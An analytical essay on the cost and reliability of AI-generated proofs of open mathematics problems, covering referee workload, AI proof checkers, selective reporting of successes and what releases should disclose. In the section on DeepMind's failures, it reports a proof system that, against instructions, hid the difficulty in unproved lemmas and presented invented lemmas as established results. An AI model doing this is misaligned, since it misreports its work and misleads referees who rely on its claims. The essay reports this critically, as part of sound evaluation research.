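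OpenAI's release of 6 October raises the same problem on a larger scale. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce. More than 200 of the results had no complete Lean proof. If one referee spent eight to ten hours on each of 200 results, the reading would take 1,600 to 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. This estimate is probably too low because some manuscripts are very long.

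### Submission 10A

Problem 10 of the June batch, about operator algebras, shows how much work can remain after a system finds the right approach. ProofCouncil's answer, submission 10A, cost $673 to produce. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix it. Only a limited number of experts could understand it as written.

The problem's contributors had expected a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student in the field to need two or three weeks to work out and write up a proof. By the referee's estimate, the draft could save more than half of that time. But the remaining days of work would fall to an expert instead of a student, who would have learned something from doing the proof. The other referee who recorded a recommendation was less sure that the answer could lead to a publishable paper, so the expert's work might not produce one.

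ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem cost $8 and received the same verdict, major revisions. ProofCouncil's answer cost $665 more and may have been more developed, but a mathematician still could not use it without further work.

### Why a convincing wrong proof takes longer to read

A referee can reject a proof after finding one fatal error, but can accept it only after checking everything the result depends on. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and each takes half an hour to check. If the conclusion is plainly false, the referee can stop after a few minutes. If the only error is in step 18, a referee who reads in order needs nine hours to find it, almost as long as the ten hours needed to check a correct proof.

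When a proof seems to have a gap, the referee may have to work out whether the gap is real and whether anyone could fill it. On Problem 8, the referees rejected Momus's answer right away. ProofCouncil's answer also failed, but the referees spent a lot of time trying to fill its gap.

The price of an answer is a poor guide to how long it takes to reject. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 cost $11, but three specialists read it, and its misuse of a cited result was subtle. ProofCouncil's failed attempt at Problem 4 cost $951, but it included a statement that the result was not proved, so reviewers did not have to find that out themselves.

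Better systems may make checking harder for a while. ProofCouncil's developers examined the three June problems that no system solved and found that in some cases the systems lacked a critical idea, while in others they had the right overall approach but did not get all the details to work (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The second kind of attempt looks more like a proof and so takes longer to reject. As systems improve, a smaller share of their answers will be wrong, but each remaining error may be harder to find.

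Correct proofs can also be slow to read. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the correct June answers were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

### What AI checkers catch and miss

AI systems can look almost as reliable as people at judging proofs of competition problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports an accuracy of 90.4% for human judges and 89.3% for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. It also tested ten weaker models.

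A model can score well on a mixed set of proofs and still accept wrong proofs of hard problems. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test of GPT-5 on 48 attempts at two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 accepted seven, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Giving it a correct solution or taking a majority of five judgements did not eliminate these errors. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports that the 20 models tested still fell short of expert-level agreement.

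Research proofs are harder to judge. For *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) had AI models prove lemmas from recent papers and judge the proofs, then asked experts to review 44 that the AI judges had accepted. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* compares AI checkers' objections with those of First Proof's June referees, and with errors that authors had disclosed in 100 arXiv papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives results for OSVerify, in which one AI agent points out possible errors and another decides whether each is real.

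| Checker and material | What it missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on research lemmas (Peyronnet and colleagues) | Experts did not confirm 17% to 33% of the accepted proofs, depending on the model | Not measured |
| GPT-5.5 on June answers, one run (*Pseudo-Formalization*) | 46% of the referees' errors, or 34% when it checked the proof in separate blocks | About a quarter of its objections matched none of the referees' |
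| GPT-5.4 mini on arXiv papers, eight runs (*Pseudo-Formalization*) | About 40% of the disclosed errors | Several unmatched objections per paper, some of which may be real errors |
| OSVerify with a deliberately weak model on First Proof answers (*Notes on Generative AI*) | 42% of invalid proofs, or 38% with extra training | At most 5% of valid proofs |

The 5% limit in the last row was a condition of the test. A single AI judge could meet it only by accepting every proof, and a vote among 16 judgements missed 64% of the invalid proofs. Stronger models would probably do better.

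How useful such a checker is depends on how many of the proofs are valid. Suppose it rejects 5% of valid proofs and misses 38% of invalid ones. If 50 of 100 proofs are valid, it passes about 67, of which 19 (28%) are wrong. If only ten are valid, it passes about 44, of which 34 (78%) are wrong. Experts would still have to read every proof it passed, so the checker would save them more reading in the second case, although its approval would be less reliable.

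AI judges also disagree with one another. In May 2026, three of them checked the same 120 proofs by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 itself accepted 49, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 62 and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79, so at least 30 proofs got different verdicts. When Peyronnet and colleagues had the AI judge check every step separately, it tended to reject proofs for imprecision that a person would consider insignificant.

In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), one author reviewed ten proofs in theoretical computer science that an AI had accepted and found all ten correct. If one in five accepted proofs were wrong, all ten would still be correct about 11% of the time. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* reports that an AI-assisted procedure reduced the number of wrongly accepted proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. For computer code submitted as proof, the procedure raised agreement with human graders from 54.2% to 63.3%, so it and the graders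 still disagreed more than a third of the time.

Running more checks does not always help. Twelve rounds with Claude and Codex found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify, which used an older OpenAI model than Codex did, then found an error and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected. An OSVerify run takes one to five hours and uses less than a tenth of a weekly subscription allowance. This example comes from a mathematician who helped develop both the proof and OSVerify, so it shows what the tool can find but not how often it succeeds.

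### Work that stayed with people

Someone has to decide which of a checker's objections are real. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes an AI judge that compared formal statements with the originals. It raised 78 objections to a set of 143 graduate-level statements, and 38 of the objections were false alarms. A reviewer who accepted them all would have changed many statements that were already correct.

AI checkers can find errors that people have missed. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed them. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For another seven, the audits found that the published theorem was false as stated because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team examined each finding before changing anything. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026)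 summarises a review of the FrontierMath benchmark in which AI-assisted checks reported fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People later found errors of some kind in 42% of them.

Formalization removes most of the line-by-line reading but still takes money and expert work. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports spending about $25,000 on AI subscriptions and servers, which doesn't include the work of three engineers and a group of mathematicians. The mathematicians reviewed the final theorem and the main intermediate statements, and helped when the proof got stuck. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), which describes a smaller project, reports that producing a formal proof took about as much effort as writing a polished paper. Its author could not rely on the AI to make sure that the theorem kept its intended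 meaning.

Without a formal proof, people may have to do most of the reading. *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026) used the QED harness to produce 66 candidate proofs for about $600 in less than 36 hours. An AI verifier accepted 14, which experts then confirmed were correct. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 Pro spent 12 and a half hours on verification alone, but its critiques did not catch every error. The paper concludes that working with AI mostly moves human effort from producing arguments to verifying them.

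Expert checking can remain unfinished long after a proof appears. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive error in OpenAI's ten August results, but did not conclude that people had independently reconstructed every written proof. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) went through a software check that repeated its calculations and two outside AI-assisted audits. Nobody had yet independently worked through every long argument line by line, so the author published it as a preliminary report and asked readers to send in errors.

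## What reported successes leave out

Referees can check only the proofs they receive. If a company announces ten solved problems, its system may have attempted ten problems or ten thousand, and the ten proofs would look the same. To calculate a success rate, readers also need the total number of problems or attempts, which a list of solved problems does not include.

Adding up published results from many companies doesn't show how often AI fails. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted mathematics papers, has a table of open problems, but it includes only those the survey classifies as fully resolved. Failed attempts at other problems don't appear in it. The survey warns readers not to treat its results as a definitive count of the open problems AI has solved.

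### Tao's lecture at the 2026 congress

Terence Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on his July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, reduces the claim that AI can do research mathematics to the claim that some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will manage some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. Each "some" leaves a detail unspecified, and people who assume different details can disagree about AI while looking at the same proof.

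Tao complains that most of the evidence does not come from controlled tests. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his complaints into four shortcomings:

- **Reporting bias:** People announce successes but not failures.
- **Costs:** They often don't say how many attempts or how much computing a result took.
- **Human scaffolding:** Outsiders can't tell how far mathematicians guided the system.
- **Contamination:** Some or all of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

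Their fifth point is that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems. This makes it hard to tell which model is better or when models first became able to solve a given problem.

Tao objects that the record of AI systems' attempts to prove theorems leaves out their failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he described it as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." In the rest of the lecture, he assumes that AI systems will soon be able to prove theorems for a reasonable share of research tasks.

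OpenAI described the ten proofs it released in August as "a selection of ten results". Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems had cost as much without producing a solution. Even the cost of the successes was unclear. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the computing needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000, which sounds like a total for all ten. Willison took it to mean less than $2,000 for each, which would make the total up to ten times as high.

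### OpenAI's October figures

For its October release, OpenAI did say how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000 according to TechSpot, and it published results on 372 of them. The success rate depends on which results are counted. The second and third rows below use percentages reported by Leech and colleagues.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
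| A problem described as fully solved (63% of 372) | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof (42% of 372) | About 156 | 3.9% |

The first row includes about 100 problems for which the model solved only special cases. Errors that experts find later would lower the first two figures.

The rate also depends on which problems are counted. Leech and colleagues note that the apparent solutions cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, but it is a success rate only if the model attempted all 500.

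Leech and colleagues also compare the October result with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They do not say how many problems the 45% covered, who chose them, how many attempts the model had or whether partial answers counted. The figure does not appear in OpenAI's October announcement. A 45% rate on 4,000 problems would mean 1,800 solutions, so the two rates almost certainly come from very different tests. The fall from 45% to 9.3% is therefore not evidence that the model got worse, and the 45% does not show that the model solves nearly half of the open problems it tries.

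OpenAI's compute figure, an average equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, similarly leaves out the problems that produced no result. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published result and 51 per full solution. The true figures could be higher, since a system that finds no proof may keep working until it reaches a limit.

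### Two tests that reported their failures

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) describes running Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős problem statements then available in *Formal Conjectures*. The system drafts a proof in Lean and revises it in response to error messages. The researchers stopped each search if it had found no proof after 3,000 "episodes", or sessions of revision. The system resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the nine unambiguous, and the rate is 1.1% if only those are counted.

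The team also examined a random sample of the failures. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when it was instructed not to. For several problems, its best drafts depended on lemmas that it had invented but described as established results. Lean did not accept these drafts as proofs because the lemmas were unproved, but a referee reading an ordinary-language answer would have had to notice the missing proofs.

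Epoch AI released its test, FrontierMath Erdős, in September. Thomas Bloom picked the problems from the 652 still open on his website, choosing only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimates that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before August 2026, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page.

Each model got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. The other four models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic) resolved none.

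| | DeepMind (May 2026) | FrontierMath Erdős (September 2026) | OpenAI (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 353 Erdős statements that already existed in Lean | 68 conjectures chosen for interest and difficulty | About 4,000 open problems |
| Limit or effort per problem | 3,000 episodes | $300 and 72 hours | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result |
| Required answer | Lean proof | Lean proof | A written proof, with Lean for some |
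| Successes | 9 (2.5%) | 2 (3%) for the best model | 372 (9.3%), of which about 234 full (5.9%) |

The first two rates are almost equal, but the systems may not be equally good, because their problems were chosen differently. DeepMind's set was whatever volunteers had formalized, including parts and variants of problems, while Epoch's contained only problems that looked hard. The sample of 68 problems is also small, so 2 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

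Such scores also go out of date quickly. The 17 problems solved by 29 October make up 25% of the set, but that figure includes solutions from anyone who tried, on any budget, so it is not a score for any one model.

### Choosing the problems

A company could truthfully report very different success rates for the same model, depending on which problems it chose. *OEIS Open* uses 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and its solutions must also be Lean proofs. It reports that GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of them with a cap of $50 each. On FrontierMath Erdős, the same model resolved none with six times the budget. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a set of 100 sequence conjectures, with a cap of $200, and none of Epoch's 68 problems.

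The sequence conjectures are also useful for comparing systems, because a gain on the same problems is much better evidence of progress than a difference between results announced for different problems. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the 492, or 9%, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the same set a few months later at a similar cost.

Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. A success rate on these problems may not carry over to geometry or analysis.

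Mathematicians often choose problems because they suit the tool. Gergely Bérczi, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, identified suitable problems for AlphaProof Nexus and validated its solutions, according to Aarhus University. In algebraic geometry, the team gave the system eight problems, four of them open. It solved two of the open problems, a success rate of 50%, which is about 20 times its rate on the Erdős statements. Giving a new tool the problems it is most likely to solve is sensible, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to how it would do on problems chosen for other reasons.

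Selection can also affect a comparison between two versions of a system. DeepMind tested simpler versions of AlphaProof Nexus on the nine statements that the full version had solved. The simplest version solved all nine, but cost more to run on the harder ones. Nobody tested it on the 344 statements that the full version had failed to solve, so it may have been able to solve some of those.

### Choosing the attempts

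A system that fails once may succeed if it tries again. After the scored run, Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, and published the outcomes. Counting all runs, the model resolved Problem 74 in six of six attempts and Problem 126 in four of four. It resolved Problem 1 in two of four, and Problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. It completed 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and resolved none of them.

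"Solved 5 of 68" and "solved 2 of 68" are both true of the same model. The higher number shows what it can do with repeated attempts, and the lower one shows what to expect from a single $300 run.

The difference in cost is far larger. The cheapest successful runs on the five problems cost $47, $154, $363, $405 and $617. If a company had done this work and published only those runs, readers would see five proofs for $1,586, or about $317 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solved problem. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000 for the scored run alone.

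DeepMind's figure of "a few hundred dollars" per problem needs the same caution, because it appears to exclude unsuccessful runs. *h1* (2026), which tests another system that writes Lean proofs, says it follows DeepMind in reporting cost "conditional on success". All 16 of its runs on Erdős Problem 125 ended in software timeouts, so this convention gives no cost figure for that problem. If DeepMind's nine successful searches and 344 unsuccessful ones had each cost $300, the total would have been nearly $12,000 per solution.

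### Human steering

A success may also depend on what people told the system. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to write prompts that presented the problem as easier than it was. A prompt like that contains no mathematical idea, but it takes experience to write, and another user might fail with the same model.

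People contributed more to DeepMind's work on a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem is whether two particular families of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus first settled a version in which the functions take real values, but Green explained that he had meant complex values. The system could not immediately prove that version. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample, the team formally stated the question of whether it worked, and the system proved that it did. The system produced the final proof itself, but the question it answered was much narrower than Green's. Tsoukalas and colleagues fairly say that their agent "helped resolve" the problem.

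Dent reports that OpenAI says most of its October results came from one prompt to one agent. If so, people had little room to steer the agent, although a single prompt can still contain a hint. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check the prompts for the rest. They also point out that the result on the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure.

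### How selection changes what a referee sees

Many systems use an AI checker to discard bad proofs before any person reads them. Suppose 10% of a system's attempts are correct, and the checker passes 95% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct and 900 are wrong. The checker passes 95 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones, so the share of correct proofs among those that reach a referee is

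95/(95 + 45) ≈ 68%.

A referee who sees only these 140 proofs would find an error in almost a third of them, even though the checker makes the right decision 95% of the time. From that, the referee would think the system was right about two times in three, when it was right one time in ten.

As with the weaker checkers described earlier, the share of passed proofs that are correct depends heavily on the share of attempts that are correct. If half of the attempts were correct, 95% of the proofs that pass would be too, but if 1% were, the figure would be only 16%. A referee can't tell these cases apart when a company reports its checker's accuracy but not its failed attempts. In DeepMind's January 2026 study of 700 Erdős problems, fewer than a third of the answers that the AI verifier had passed were valid proofs, even counting valid proofs of a misread question.

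Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the system cannot solve a problem and each wrong proof has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k wrong proofs passes is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

If a checker has a 5% chance of accepting a wrong proof, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% after ten wrong attempts and 64% after 20. It first exceeds 50% at 14 attempts. These figures hold only if the checker's mistakes are independent. If it reacts in the same way to every version of the same bad argument, further attempts raise the chance by less.

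Now suppose a company has 100 problems. Its system always solves ten of them and never solves the other 90, much as GPT-6 Astra always solved Problem 74 and never solved most of the others. With one attempt at each problem, about 9.5 correct proofs and 4.5 wrong ones pass the checker, so 68% of the proofs the referee receives are again correct. With up to ten attempts at each problem, stopping when a proof passes, correct proofs pass for nearly all ten solvable problems, but wrong proofs also pass for about 36 of the others. Only 22% of the proofs the referee receives are then correct. The system and the checker are no worse than before, but the checker has had more chances to pass a wrong proof.

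Price's method has this structure. He asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh session check it, and repeats until a solution looks workable. The extra rounds can repair errors, so his results may be much better than the example suggests. But a specialist who receives the final version should ask how many rejected versions came before it.

Lean largely removes this risk, because a wrong proof of a correct formal statement has almost no chance of passing however many times the system tries. Adamczewski and Bloom could therefore run 172 unsuccessful attempts without creating any work for referees. If the formal statement contains a mistake, though, repeated attempts make the system more likely to find a proof that exploits it.

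### What one correct proof supports

A correct proof of an open problem, such as Problem 1 in Epoch's test, is valuable whatever the success rate. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The question dates from 1931, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

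GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that no fixed fraction works. Its solution in the scored run cost $405, which was over the $300 limit, so it didn't count toward the model's score. Mathematicians have no reason to care about the limit, and they can use the result whether the system succeeded in two of four attempts or two of four thousand.

But a proof does not support every claim that a company might attach to it:

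| Claim | Is one correct proof enough? |
|---|---|
| The theorem is true | Yes |
| The system can solve such a problem by itself | Only with a record of what people contributed |
| It solves such problems regularly | No. Readers need the results for a fixed set of problems |
| It does so cheaply | No. The cost must include failed attempts |
| Its next proof is probably correct | No. Readers need to know how many of its earlier claimed proofs were wrong |
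| It is better than a rival | No. Both systems must attempt the same problems on the same terms |

Tao thinks nobody should publish a result unless its authors can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if it has been formally verified. He also worries that the number of solved problems will stop being a good measure of mathematical progress once companies start trying to raise it. The number was a reasonable measure in the past because solving a hard problem usually also produced new techniques and trained new researchers, but an AI system can solve problems without doing either.

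### What a release should disclose

The Leiden Declaration asks authors for a section on the tools and computing resources they used. In the recommendation that Tao quotes, nothing requires them to report attempts that failed. For readers to judge a system as well as its proofs, a release would need to include:

- the exact statement of every problem the system attempted, and how someone chose them
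- the number of attempts at each problem, and the rule for deciding which one to publish
- the total cost, including attempts that produced nothing
- the prompts, and any hints, corrections or changes to the question that people supplied along the way
- separate counts of full solutions, special cases, variants and results already in the literature
- who or what checked each proof, and how many claimed proofs those checks rejected
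- the model's training cutoff and the sources it could search

FrontierMath Erdős provides most of the information that reported successes leave out, including the cost of each success and the number of failed runs. OpenAI's October release gave the approximate number of problems and the average amount of computing per result, but it included prompts for only ten results.

Companies may not want to reveal which problems they are working on, since rivals could try to solve them first. They could publish an encrypted list before starting and release the key with the results, much as First Proof did with its answers in February. Nobody could then remove the failures from the list.
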